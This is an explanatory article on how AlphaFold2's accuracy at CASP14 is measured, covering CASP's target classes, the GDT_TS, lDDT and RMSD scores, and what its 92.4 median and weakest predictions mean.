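# Measuring the size of AlphaFold2's jump in accuracy at CASP14

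## The CASP contest and how its targets are sorted

AlphaFold2 is a computer program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, the order of the chemical units in its chain. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, entered it in the 2020 round of CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a blind test held every two years since 1994. In that round, CASP14, AlphaFold2 finished far ahead of every other entrant, with a median score of 92.4 out of 100 over all targets and 87.0 over the hardest class. The size of the jump depends on which accuracy score is used, which proteins are counted and which earlier rate of progress is taken as normal.

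### Sequence and structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue and write the sequence as a string of letters, one per residue. In the cell, the chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. The protein's structure is the positions of its atoms after folding.

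A protein's sequence is easy to get because it can be read from DNA, but its structure is much harder to determine. Laboratories mostly use X-ray crystallography, which means growing a crystal of the protein and working out the structure from the way the crystal scatters X-rays. A single protein can take years. When DeepMind announced the CASP14 result in *AlphaFold* (2020), public databases held about 180 million protein sequences but only around 170,000 structures.

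There was good reason to think a computer could close this gap. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They have revealed proteins’ secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024), its background to that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, describes how the American scientist Christian Anfinsen unfolded a protein, let it refold and got the same shape every time. He concluded in 1961 that a protein's sequence alone determines its structure. But in 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain of only 100 amino acids could in theory take at least 10^47 shapes, so a random search through them would take longer than the age of the universe.

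Levinthal's calculation rules out trying every shape, but it does not explain why prediction stayed hard for fifty years. A real chain does not search at random. CASP's organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), write in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that the fall in free energy as the chain folds is enough to guide it. Prediction stayed hard because nobody could reliably follow that fall by calculation. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, recall that in the first CASP, energy calculations seemed only to make the errors in a model worse. Later physics-based methods had some impressive successes with small proteins but did not scale to larger ones.

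Predictions based on the known structure of a related protein did work. Proteins that descend from a common ancestor keep much the same shape even after their sequences have drifted far apart, so a predictor can use a relative's structure as a template. When predictors found no template in 1994, their predictions were close to random. CASP's difficulty classes grew out of this difference between targets with and without templates.

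### How a round works

In the early 1990s several groups reported fast progress in prediction, but Lupas and colleagues write that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the structure. John Moult of the University of Maryland and colleagues therefore set up CASP, a test in which nobody could look up the answer.

Before each round, the organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures the laboratories are about to solve, or have solved but not yet made public. Each of these proteins is called a target. The organisers post its sequence, and competing groups send back models, which are predicted structures with a position for each atom. The organisers then compare the models with the experimental structure. The first CASP14 sequences went out in May 2020, the main modelling season ended in August, and the results came out at an online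 conference that opened on 30 November.

CASP's *Registration Instructions* distinguish two kinds of entry. A regular entry, which most people in the field call a human or expert entry, may combine human knowledge with machine methods and usually has at least three weeks per target. A server entry is a fully automatic program that must return its models within 72 hours. CASP publishes the servers' models soon after the server deadline and allows expert groups to start from them, which many did. For one target, T1100, Lupas and colleagues found that eleven other groups among the top 20 had submitted coordinates from a public server run by the Chinese company Tencent, with minor changes at most. There are therefore fewer independent attempts than competitors.

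Jumper, Evans and colleagues report in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* that DeepMind's team competed as a human entry and submitted no server models. "Human" refers to the rules and deadline the entry followed. Comparing AlphaFold2 with the best server therefore means comparing an entry that had three weeks with one that had three days.

The team had competed once before, in CASP13 in 2018, with a system called AlphaFold, which also came first. AlphaFold2 is a new design rather than a larger version of that system. AlphaFold used a neural network to predict distances between residues and then fitted a structure to them in a separate step, while AlphaFold2's network predicts atomic coordinates directly from the sequence. The two are easily confused because DeepMind's 2020 announcement called both of them "AlphaFold".

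A group may submit up to five models for each target, and it labels the one it ranks highest as model 1. The first-model score is the score of model 1. The best-of-five score is the score of whichever model turns out to be closest to experiment, which the group could not know when it submitted. If a group's five models score 71, 64, 78, 75 and 69, in its order of preference, its first-model score is 71 and its best-of-five score is 78. The best-of-five score can never be lower than the first-model score, so comparing one group's best-of-five score with another's first-model score is biased in favor of the group scored on its best of five.

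Whether groups were judged by their first models or their best ones hardly affected the order of finish in 2020. Kinch, Pei and colleagues (2021), in *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round*, ranked the groups on hard targets by their first models, and only sixth and seventh place changed when they used best models instead. The choice can matter more when measuring the size of a gain, and the chart of progress from round to round in DeepMind's announcement uses the best of five models.

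Independent assessors judge the results. They see group numbers without names, and CASP's *14th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* bars them from competing in the category they assess. In August 2020, the organisers and assessors met online to discuss the strange results of group 427. Nick Grishin, the assessor for hard targets, remarked that the group was either close to solving the problem or cheating. Andrei Lupas, the assessor for high-accuracy models, could test this because his laboratory had X-ray data on a membrane protein from a heat-loving microbe but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure from them. No solved structure existed that could have leaked. The protein became target T1100, and group 427's models were good enough to solve it. The group turned out to be AlphaFold2. The test covered only one target, but it was a strong check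 against cheating.

According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, 97 research groups from 19 countries tested 215 methods in CASP14 and submitted more than 67,000 predictions. Those totals cover six categories, including the refinement of existing models and the prediction of which residues touch. CASP (2020) lists 149 entries, 47 of them servers, in the category where AlphaFold2 made its jump, the structure of single protein chains. Some laboratories ran several entries, so there are more entries than research groups.

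### From targets to evaluation units

CASP14 released 84 structure targets. According to Kinch, Schaeffer and colleagues (2021) in *Target classification in the 14th round of the critical assessment*, the organisers cancelled 14, mostly because laboratories did not deliver structures in time, and set two aside for a separate assessment, leaving the official count of 68. However, CASP14 scored predictions on 96 smaller objects called evaluation units.

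The extra step is needed because many proteins consist of several domains, compact parts that fold more or less on their own and can sit at different angles to one another. The usual scores are calculated by superimposing the whole model on the whole experimental structure as if both were rigid. A model with two perfect domains and a wrong angle between them therefore scores badly, although most of it is right. Scoring each domain separately avoids this problem but no longer tests the angle between domains.

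To decide where to split a target, the assessors start with domain boundaries that computer programs propose, then correct them by eye and by comparison with known proteins. They then plot each submitted model's score on the whole target against its combined score on the separate domains. If the models do clearly better on the separate domains, the assessors split the target. If there is little difference and known structures show the same domains in the same arrangement, they keep it whole. They also split a target when its relatives are known to switch between arrangements, because a predictor cannot tell which arrangement the experiment captured.

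Target T1053, a bacterial protein, is a clear case for splitting because a sequence search finds templates for only one of its two domains. That domain resembles the protein kinases, a well-known family of enzymes, while the other is a bundle of helices. The assessors split the target into two units, T1053-D1 and T1053-D2. They kept the first two domains of T1052, a protein from a virus that infects *Salmonella*, as one unit because those domains are arranged just as they are in a known relative.

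These decisions affect the scores. In T1061, part of the tail of another virus, Kinch and colleagues merged four domains into a single unit. The best model from any group scored 77.1 on that unit. If the assessors had split it in two, the best scores from the same predictions would have been 88.0 and 89.6, more than ten points higher.

*Target Classification in the 14th Round of the Critical Assessment* (Kinch, Kryshtafovych and Grishin, 2020) reports that 48 targets became one unit each and another 19 yielded the remaining 48 units, for a total of 67 targets. The exception is T1044, a viral enzyme of more than 2,100 residues, which the organisers cut up before the round began. They feared that the pandemic would leave them short of targets, so they released nine of its pieces as separate targets. Eight of the nine are in the hardest class, where they make up more than a third of the 23 units.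 The median over that class therefore depends heavily on one unusual protein, and on pieces of it that might not fold into a stable shape by themselves.

### The four difficulty classes

The assessors sort each evaluation unit into one of four classes according to how much known structures could help in predicting it. "TBM" stands for template-based modelling and "FM" for free modelling.

| Class | Help from known structures | Units in CASP14 |
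|---|---|---|
| TBM-easy | A close relative serves as a straightforward template | 27 |
| TBM-hard | A relative exists, but it is harder to find or to use | 31 |
| FM/TBM | Only remote structural relatives | 15 |
| FM | No detectable similarity to a known structure | 23 |

Sorting the units was more complicated in practice than the definitions in the table. Kinch and colleagues computed two measures of similarity for each unit. The first is how confidently a sequence search finds a protein of known structure, and over how much of the chain. The second is how closely the best-matching known structure resembles the target's real shape. They plotted the average of the two against the average GDT_TS (the 0 to 100 score used for CASP's headline figures) that the top 20 servers reached with their first models. Position on this plot determined the class of most units, and the assessors used further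 statistics and some judgement to classify the borderline ones.

So the classes reflect both how hard a unit looked and, in part, how hard it proved to predict. T1065s2 has an entirely new fold, but it went into FM/TBM rather than FM because the servers had done well on it. Three other units, which are simple pairs of helices with no recognisable relative, went into TBM-hard. Conversely, T1041 has a distant relative of known structure, but its shape has diverged so far that it counts as FM.

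Units that servers predict well tend to move out of FM, the hardest class, leaving it weighted toward units on which servers did poorly. AlphaFold2 had no server entry, and its scores did not enter this part of the sorting. Some of AlphaFold2's lead over the rest of the field on FM units may therefore come from how the class is defined, but the published classification gives no estimate of how much.

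Papers differ in how they classify the borderline FM/TBM units. Kinch and colleagues pool them with FM in their assessment of hard targets, and so report on 38 units. *Improving deep learning protein monomer and complex structure prediction using DeepMSA2* also counts them as free modelling, while *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* counts them as template-based. A statement about "free-modelling targets" in CASP14 can therefore refer to 23 units or to 38, and the larger set is somewhat easier.

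The mix of targets also changes from one round to the next, because CASP uses whatever proteins laboratories are working on. In CASP13, nearly half of the units belonged to the same protein family as a known structure. In CASP14 only a quarter did, and 44% of the units came from viruses, whose proteins change quickly and tend to look unlike their relatives. Kinch and colleagues also kept domains together more often than earlier assessors had, which lowered scores generally. Both changes made the CASP14 set harder than the CASP13 set, so comparing overall scores between the two rounds will, if anything, understate how much the methods improved.

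## How GDT_TS and lDDT score a predicted structure

CASP's main measure of accuracy for each evaluation unit is GDT_TS (global distance test, total score). It uses only one atom per residue, the alpha carbon, which is the backbone atom where the side chain branches off. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and measures how far each alpha carbon in the model is from the same atom in the experimental structure, in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). Neighbouring alpha carbons are about 3.8 Å apart, so an error of 4 Å can put a residue where its neighbour should be.

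### Counting residues within four cutoffs

The Prediction Center's *Results Table HELP*, the key to the score tables on CASP's website, gives the formula:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of the target's residues whose alpha carbons lie within 1 Å of their experimental positions, and P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 Å. Because the percentages are out of all the target's residues, any residue a group leaves out of its model counts as a miss at all four cutoffs.

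CASP added a stricter version, GDT_HA (for "high accuracy"), in its seventh round in 2006. According to the overview of that round, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, the aim was to capture small but significant improvements in models that were already good. GDT_HA drops the 8 Å cutoff and adds one at 0.5 Å:

GDT_HA = (P0.5 + P1 + P2 + P4) / 4

Suppose a model has ten residues, with errors of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.5, 1.8, 2.5, 3.5, 5, 7 and 12 Å.

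| Cutoff | Residues within it | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Å | 1 | 10 |
| 1 Å | 3 | 30 |
| 2 Å | 5 | 50 |
| 4 Å | 7 | 70 |
| 8 Å | 9 | 90 |

The same model has a GDT_TS of (30 + 50 + 70 + 90) / 4 = 60 and a GDT_HA of (10 + 30 + 50 + 70) / 4 = 40. The two formulas share three of their four terms, so the gap between the scores is always a quarter of the difference between P8 and P0.5, or at most 25 points.

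Each cutoff is twice the one before it, so the scale is roughly logarithmic. If every residue in a model had the same error, an error of 8 Å would score 25, 4 Å would score 50, 2 Å would score 75 and 1 Å would score 100. A gain of 25 points can therefore mean that the typical error fell from 8 Å to 4 Å or from 2 Å to 1 Å. Once every residue is within 1 Å, further improvement adds nothing to GDT_TS, although it can still raise GDT_HA.

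The doubling also means a model's GDT_HA equals the GDT_TS it would have if all its errors were twice as large. Doubling the ten errors above gives 0.8, 1.4, 1.8, 3, 3.6, 5, 7, 10, 14 and 24 Å, which have a GDT_TS of 40.

Because GDT_TS uses fixed cutoffs, a small movement can change the score when a larger one does not. In the ten-residue model, moving the residue at 1.8 Å out to 2.1 Å lowers GDT_TS by 2.5 points, because it crosses the 2 Å cutoff. Moving the residue at 2.5 Å out to 3.9 Å changes nothing. *A polynomial time algorithm for computing the area under a GDT curve* argues for replacing the four cutoffs with the whole curve of percentage against distance. It gives the extreme example of an invented four-helix bundle with two almost identical models, one of which scores about 87.5 and the other much lower, because so many residues lie close to a cutoff. Over a set as large as CASP14's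 96 units, these effects should mostly cancel out, but they are a reason not to read much into a difference of a few points on a single target.

### The search for the best superposition

The example took the ten errors as given, but a residue's error depends on how the program lays the model over the experimental structure. No single placement is right for every purpose. One may match half of the protein almost perfectly and leave the other half far off, while another may leave the whole protein moderately off.

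GDT_TS deals with this by using a separate placement for each cutoff, chosen to bring the most residues within that cutoff. According to the documentation of LGA, the program behind CASP's scores, the search starts from every run of three residues in the protein and from longer stretches that already match well. For each starting piece, LGA calculates the rotation and shift that best lay its atoms over their counterparts. It then finds all the residues that this placement brings within the cutoff, recalculates the placement from that larger set, and drops any residue that now falls outside. It repeats these steps until the set stops changing, then reports the largest set found from any starting piece.

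The search is approximate because LGA does not test every possible placement. Any set it finds fits within the cutoff, so a reported GDT_TS can be slightly too low but not too high.

A sample result in the documentation, for a model of 72 residues, shows how different the placements can be. LGA fitted 13 residues within 1 Å, 14 within 2 Å, 22 within 4 Å and all 72 within 8 Å. The percentages are 18.06, 19.44, 30.56 and 100, which gives a GDT_TS of 42.0. No single placement gives all four percentages. The placement that fits 13 residues within 1 Å leaves the whole protein badly misaligned, with an average error of 25.7 Å. The placement for the 8 Å cutoff has an average error of 5.65 Å but fits almost no residues exactly. The 8 Å cutoff, a loose test for a protein this small, contributes 25 of the model's 42 points.

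### RMSD and the misplaced tail

Those average errors are root-mean-square deviations, or RMSDs. RMSD is the measure that most biologists know, and CASP's assessors relied on it in the first rounds. To calculate it, square the error of each atom, take the mean of the squares, and take the square root of that:

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the errors of the n atoms. Lower is better, and a perfect model has an RMSD of zero.

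For the ten-residue model, the squared errors add up to 243.45, so the RMSD is √24.3, or 4.9 Å. The residue with the 12 Å error contributes 144 of that total, more than the other nine together. If its error grew from 12 to 30 Å, the RMSD would double to 10 Å. GDT_TS would still be 60, because the residue was already outside the widest cutoff.

This is a real problem for proteins, whose chains often end in loose tails. Take a model of 100 residues in which every residue is 0.8 Å from its correct position. Its RMSD is 0.8 Å and its GDT_TS is 100. Now swing the last five residues 30 Å out of place and leave the rest alone. The RMSD rises to 6.8 Å, which would normally suggest a poor model, while GDT_TS falls only to 95. (In practice a program would choose the placement with the lowest RMSD. That would tilt the whole model a little towards the tail and bring the figure down somewhat, at the price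 of adding errors to the 95 good residues.)

Mariani, Biasini and colleagues (2013), in *lDDT*, list two further faults of RMSD as a score for a prediction contest. It depends heavily on the choice of superposition, and it does not account for missing parts. A group unsure of the tail could improve its RMSD, but not its GDT_TS, by leaving out those five residues.

These faults led CASP to adopt the global distance test, which Lupas and colleagues date to the third round, in 1998, and Mariani and colleagues to the fourth, in 2000. Lupas and colleagues prefer it because, unlike RMSD, it separates a poor model with some correct stretches from one that is wrong throughout. That distinction mattered a great deal when most models of hard targets were poor, but it matters less for accurate models. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider RMSD a suitable measure for almost all of the best models in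 CASP14.

### lDDT compares distances inside the structure

The local distance difference test (lDDT) does not use superposition. The assessors of template-based models introduced it at CASP9 in 2010, and Mariani and colleagues defined it in full in a 2013 paper.

To calculate lDDT, you take every pair of atoms that belong to different residues and are less than 15 Å apart in the experimental structure. This limit is called the inclusion radius. For each pair, you compare the distance between the atoms in the experimental structure with the distance in the model. The model has preserved the distance if the two values agree to within a set tolerance. If either atom is missing from the model, the distance counts as not preserved. lDDT is the average of the fractions of distances preserved at tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. It runs from 0 to 1, although many papers multiply it by 100.

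The tolerances in lDDT are the same four numbers as the cutoffs in GDT_HA, which limit how far an atom can be from its correct position after superposition. In lDDT they limit the error in the distance between two atoms, and that distance stays the same however the model is moved or rotated.

In a small example, four atoms from different residues, A, B, C and D, lie in a straight line at 0, 5, 10 and 16 Å in the experimental structure and at 0, 5.3, 10.7 and 19 Å in the model. Of the six pairs, the one between A and D is excluded because its experimental distance of 16 Å is beyond the inclusion radius.

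| Pair | Distance in experiment | Distance in model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 5.0 Å | 5.3 Å | 0.3 Å |
| B–C | 5.0 Å | 5.4 Å | 0.4 Å |
| A–C | 10.0 Å | 10.7 Å | 0.7 Å |
| C–D | 6.0 Å | 8.3 Å | 2.3 Å |
| B–D | 11.0 Å | 13.7 Å | 2.7 Å |

The model preserves two of the five distances at the 0.5 Å tolerance, three at 1 Å, three at 2 Å and all five at 4 Å. The fractions are 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 1, and lDDT is their average, 0.65.

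Some later work calculates the average slightly differently. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* (2025) scores each atom from the pairs it belongs to and then averages over the atoms. For the four atoms above, that method gives about 0.64 instead of 0.65, so two programs that both report "lDDT" may give slightly different values for the same structure.

The choice of which atoms to include matters more. The standard lDDT uses every atom in the protein except hydrogen, including those in side chains, while GDT_TS uses only alpha carbons. *lDDT Local Distance Difference Test*, a help page on the structure-modelling site SWISS-MODEL, notes that atoms other than alpha carbons make up almost 90% of a model. A model with a perfect backbone would have a GDT_TS of 100 even if every side chain pointed the wrong way. Another version of lDDT uses only alpha carbons.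 *AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning* describes the all-atom version as more stringent, so a comparison between methods has to use the same version throughout.

The all-atom lDDT score can also include a check for impossible chemistry. If a model has bond lengths or angles far outside the normal range, or atoms that overlap, the program counts the distances from the atoms involved as not preserved. Mariani and colleagues describe a CASP9 model whose backbone fits the target well, with a GDT_HA of 81. Its lDDT was 0.68 without the check and 0.57 with it.

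In practice, a model can't reach an lDDT of 0 or 1. Side chains on a protein's surface move, so even an excellent model falls short of 1. Any plausible protein chain also contains helices and strands whose internal distances are nearly always the same, so a model with entirely the wrong shape still gets some distances right. Mariani and colleagues built 200 such models by putting one protein's side chains on the backbone of another with a different fold, and the median lDDT was 0.20.

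That floor depends on the protein. It was about 0.22 for barrel-shaped proteins and 0.28 for a class built of helices, in models that had the right overall shape but with the sequence shifted along it by many positions. One CASP9 target, T0629, was a long, thin protein whose three chains hold each other in place. Most contacts within each chain are between close neighbours, and these are easy to get right, so mediocre models of it had unusually high lDDT scores. Comparing lDDT scores for different models of one protein is therefore safer than comparing them across proteins.

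### Two domains at a wrong angle

The practical difference between GDT_TS and lDDT is clearest when a model gets the angle between domains wrong, which is the problem that leads CASP to split targets. Suppose a protein has two domains of 100 residues each, and a model reproduces both perfectly but joins them at a badly wrong angle.

The best placement for GDT_TS puts one domain's 100 residues exactly on their counterparts. The other domain is then out of position, and if none of its residues comes within 8 Å of where it should be, P1, P2, P4 and P8 are all 50. GDT_TS is therefore 50, even though every residue except those near the joint has the right surroundings. If the error in the angle were smaller, the score would be somewhat higher, because residues near the joint would stay within the wider cutoffs. LGA might also find a compromise for the 8 Å cutoff that left both domains slightly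 off, as it did with the 72-residue protein.

Every distance within a domain is exactly right in the model, so it passes all four of lDDT's tolerances. Only distances between atoms in different domains can be wrong, and lDDT scores those only if the atoms are within 15 Å of each other in the experimental structure. If one in ten of the scored pairs spans the two domains, lDDT is at least 0.90, even if the model preserves none of those distances.

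CASP9 target T0542 is a similar case. It has two domains, and one group predicted each of them accurately but set them at the wrong angle to each other. Mariani and colleagues calculated lDDT for each residue in the full-length model. Values were low where a domain's shape was wrong and along the boundary between the domains, but the rest of both domains scored well.

They also tested lDDT on all the multi-domain targets in CASP9. For each model, they calculated an all-atom score similar to GDT separately for every domain and averaged the results, which removes the effect of the angle between domains. Then they checked how well scores for the whole chain matched that average. The whole-chain GDT-like score matched it poorly, with an R² of 0.58 (1 would be a perfect match), while whole-chain lDDT had an R² of 0.89. They also used this test to choose lDDT's default inclusion radius of 15 Å.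 With a very short radius, lDDT depended only on the closest contacts and reflected little of a domain's overall shape, while with a very long one the angle between domains began to affect the score.

lDDT hardly changes with the angle between two domains. This suits automatic testing, because nobody has to decide where one domain ends and the next begins. *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes* (2025) gives this as the reason why CAMEO, a continuous test of prediction servers, made lDDT its primary score for single proteins. But the angle often matters for what the protein does, and a high lDDT is only weak evidence that the predicted angle is correct. The same paper adds i-LDDT, a version that counts only distances across interfaces, for work that focuses on how the parts are arranged.

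### lDDT and pLDDT

AlphaFold2 gives every residue it predicts a pLDDT (predicted lDDT), which is its own estimate of the lDDT the residue would get if somebody compared the model with an experimental structure. Calculating lDDT requires that structure, but pLDDT is available even for proteins that have never been studied in a laboratory. According to *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* (2025), pLDDT estimates the version of lDDT that uses only alpha carbons. pLDDT values below 50 tend to mark parts of a chain that have no fixed shape.

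Papers about AlphaFold usually give both pLDDT and lDDT on a scale from 0 to 100, and the measured lDDT can be higher or lower than the estimated pLDDT. In CASP14, groups gave their estimates as errors in ångströms. Since CASP15, CASP has asked them to submit pLDDT values with their models, and it grades these estimates separately. The Prediction Center averages the absolute difference between pLDDT and lDDT over all residues and subtracts the result from 100. If a program estimated 90 and 80 for two residues whose measured scores were 85 and 60, the differences would be 5 and 20, and the grade would be 87.5. A program can therefore get a high grade for a bad model if its estimates are correspondingly low. An average pLDDT expresses confidence in a model, so it isn't directly comparable with a GDT_TS, which is measured against the experimental structure.

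### What a given GDT_TS means

People usually judge how good a model with a score of 60 or 90 is by a short list of rules of thumb, because the formula alone does not show this. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had built an earlier neural network for structure prediction, gave one such list in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, a December 2020 blog post about the CASP14 results. Lupas and colleagues published a similar list in May 2021.

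| GDT_TS | AlQuraishi | Lupas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 | Random prediction | Largely random model |
| About 50 | Gross topology right | Overall topology correct |
| About 70 | Accurate topology | Accurate topology, both global and local |
| Above 80 | No separate level | Details increasingly correct |
| Above 90 | Small details right, including side chains | No separate level |
| Above 95 | Within experimental accuracy | As accurate as models built from experimental data |

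Topology here means the general path of the chain, that is, which helices and strands it forms and how they are arranged. Biologists also call this the fold.

The two lists agree closely, but they are probably not independent, because Lupas and colleagues cite AlQuraishi's blog elsewhere in their article. They also introduce their list with the words "very roughly". Kryshtafovych and colleagues separately support one of the levels, writing that the fold is usually correct above 50.

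The sources interpret high GDT_TS scores differently. AlQuraishi says models scoring above 90 get the fine details right, while Lupas and colleagues say this begins at 80. Both put experimental accuracy at 95, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider a model competitive with experiment above about 90, because errors in the experiments themselves put 100 out of reach. AlphaFold2's median of 92.4 over all targets falls between the 90 and 95 thresholds. Lupas and colleagues still describe it as "in the range of experimental structures", so they evidently do not apply their threshold of 95 strictly.

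GDT_TS does not measure side-chain positions, so a score above 90 can only suggest that they are right, assuming that a program that places the backbone so accurately will usually place the side chains well too. Checking the side chains requires an all-atom score.

AlQuraishi suggests reading GDT_TS as the fraction of the protein that is correctly predicted, so that 80 means about 80% is "more or less right". This is a useful first approximation, but it is misleading at low scores. A random model scores about 20 even though no part of it is usefully right, because some residues fall within 8 Å of their correct positions by chance and short pieces of helix fit almost any other helix. A model that scores 40 is therefore much more than twice as good as one that scores 20.

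Kryshtafovych and colleagues compared GDT_TS with RMSD on a large set of CASP14 models. A GDT_TS of 90 corresponded to an RMSD of about 1.5 Å over all alpha carbons, and 80 to about 2.5 Å. For example, a model of 100 residues would have a GDT_TS of 90 if 70 residues had an error of 0.7 Å, 22 had an error of 1.5 Å, six had an error of 3 Å and two had an error of 6 Å. The four percentages would be 70, 92, 98 and 100, and the RMSD would be 1.45 Å.

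The conversion depends on errors being spread roughly this way, with most residues very close and a few far off. If all 100 residues were exactly 1.5 Å off, the RMSD would be almost the same, but GDT_TS would be only 75. The model with the misplaced tail has a GDT_TS of 95 despite an RMSD of 6.8 Å.

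## AlphaFold2's median score and the targets it covers

AlphaFold2's headline score of 92.4 is the median of the GDT_TS scores that CASP calculated for each evaluation unit AlphaFold2 predicted. The units come from all four difficulty classes, and more than half of them are template-based. On the 23 free-modelling (FM) units alone, the median was 87.0.

DeepMind's 2020 announcement gives both medians, and *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) also keeps them separate. But a reader could easily mistake the higher one, 92.4, for the score on free modelling targets, the harder class. The announcement's only chart of scores comes just after the two medians and covers free modelling alone. The abstract by Jumper and colleagues gives the median of 92.4 and, in the same sentence, describes this accuracy as a first for CASP, "especially on the more difficult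 Free Modeling targets".

Using 92.4 as AlphaFold2's FM median overstates it by 5.4 points, and the error carries over into any comparison with 2018. Bouatta and colleagues put the first AlphaFold's FM median at 58.9, so the gain on that class is 28.1 points, but using 92.4 would make it 33.5.

### Why the number of targets varies

Sources give the number of targets behind the median as 92, 93, 96 or 97. Jumper and colleagues count 92 "domains", meaning evaluation units, while the organisers count 96. The four extra targets are ones the organisers judged easier than the rest and, according to Kinch and colleagues, marked in advance as "server only". CASP did not rank AlphaFold2 on them because it was a human entry.

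CASP's *TS Analysis*, the official ranking table, accordingly lists 92 domains for AlphaFold2. *Improving protein tertiary structure prediction by deep learning and distance prediction*, a paper on another CASP14 entry, divides the units open to all groups into 54 template-based ones and 38 in the FM and FM/TBM classes, and reports that the four server-only units were all template-based. All 23 FM units therefore count towards AlphaFold2's results. Leaving out four easy units probably lowered its median very little, since four more scores above 92.4 would have moved the median up by only two places in the list.

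The other two counts come from AlQuraishi's blog post *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, which gives 93 AlphaFold2 predictions and 97 targets. Each number is one higher than the official one, so the gap is still four, and the server-only units probably explain it too. The source of the extra unit is unclear. Kryshtafovych (2020), in *CASP14 data and statistics*, slides from the conference's opening day, already gave the official count of 96. Later papers, including *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR*, nevertheless repeat the figure of 93.

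These differences hardly affect the results. For example, 58 units are 63% of 92 and 60% of 96.

### The mean and the spread of scores

A median does not depend on how low the scores below it are. If AlphaFold2 had produced random models, which score about 20, for nearly half of its units, its median could still have been 92.4. AlQuraishi worried about this when he had heard only the median, but the full set of scores reassured him.

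Jumper and colleagues give three means over the 92 units, depending on which of the five submitted models they count.

| Models counted | Mean GDT_TS |
|---|---|
| First model | 88.01 |
| All five models | 87.32 |
| Best of five | 88.81 |

AlphaFold2 ranked its five models of each target by pLDDT, its estimate of their accuracy. The models it ranked first scored 0.69 points higher than the average of all five. Jumper and colleagues describe this as 86% of the greatest possible improvement, but they divide 0.69 by 0.80, which is the gap that remained between the first-ranked models and the best ones. A perfect ranking would have gained 1.49 points (88.81 − 87.32), so the actual ranking achieved 46% of the possible improvement. DeepMind's announcement does not specify whether the median of 92.4 comes from the first-ranked models or the best ones, but the means of the two sets differ by only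 0.8 points, so the answer probably matters little.

The mean for first models is 4.4 points below the median because the scores are skewed. The maximum score of 100 is only 7.6 points above the median of 92.4, while a poor model can fall 40 points or more below it. Some papers give a lower figure for the same result because they use the mean. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports AlphaFold2's accuracy as 0.88 ± 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which matches the mean.

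The best-of-five scores are spread as follows.

| GDT_TS | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 58 | 63% |
| Above 70, up to 90 | 29 | 32% |
| 70 or below | 5 | 5% |

The few failures only partly explain why the mean is below the median. The three lowest outliers that the organisers single out scored about 47, 50 and 67. Without them, the best-of-five mean would rise from 88.8 to about 90.0, still more than two points below the median. The rest of the gap comes from the 29 units in the middle row, where AlphaFold2 produced good models with some parts out of place.

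DeepMind's announcement also translates the headline score into an "average error" of about 1.6 Å. This figure is a median too. According to AlQuraishi, half of the predictions had an RMSD below 1.6 Å over their alpha carbons. A quarter were below 1 Å and three quarters were below 2.5 Å, so the error in the remaining quarter was more than one and a half times the announced figure.

### The five lowest scores

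AlphaFold2's worst predictions all seem to be in the two hardest classes. Kinch and colleagues found that five of its first models for the 38 units in these classes scored below 70. Four of the five units, T1027, T1029, T1070-D1 and T1047s2-D3, were small. The fifth had more than 150 residues and is evidently T1047s1, one of the three outliers that Kryshtafovych and colleagues discuss. This list fits AlQuraishi's description of the five as two structures determined by NMR and three parts of larger complexes.

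Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) is a way of studying a protein in solution, without growing a crystal. Much of the data consists of peaks that appear when two hydrogen atoms are close together, usually within about 5 Å. The experimenter works out which atoms produced each peak and calculates structures that fit the resulting distances. Bouatta and colleagues suggest two reasons for AlphaFold2's trouble with NMR targets. NMR structures may be less accurate than crystal structures, or AlphaFold2, which learned mostly from crystal structures, may be worse at predicting what a protein looks like in solution.

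Huang and colleagues could investigate this because they had the NMR data as well as the finished structures. They used a DP score to measure how well each structure fitted the peaks. The score is 0 for a randomly coiled chain and 1 for the best fit that the data allow. CASP14 had three targets with NMR structures, and the result was different for each.

AlphaFold2 scored a GDT_TS of about 90 on T1055, an NMR target that is part of a vaccinia virus protein. Its best model fitted the NMR data slightly better than any of the experimenters' own structures did, with a DP score of 0.63 against 0.58. AlphaFold2 could therefore predict at least some NMR targets well.

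T1029 is a 125-residue protein that helps a cyanobacterium control biofilm growth. AlphaFold2's GDT_TS was only 46 to 47, but the experimental structure fit its own data poorly. The structure's DP scores, which measure that fit, were between 0.19 and 0.27, and more than half of the models submitted to CASP14 scored better. The experimenters had relied on peaks they could assign unambiguously and had left out many others.

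Huang's team, which included two people who had prepared the original protein samples, picked the peaks in the spectra again. They used AlphaFold2's five models to begin working out which atoms had produced which peaks. Then they calculated a new structure from the resulting distances, starting from a stretched-out chain. The new structure had DP scores of 0.66 to 0.69, and AlphaFold2's GDT_TS against it was 89 to 90.

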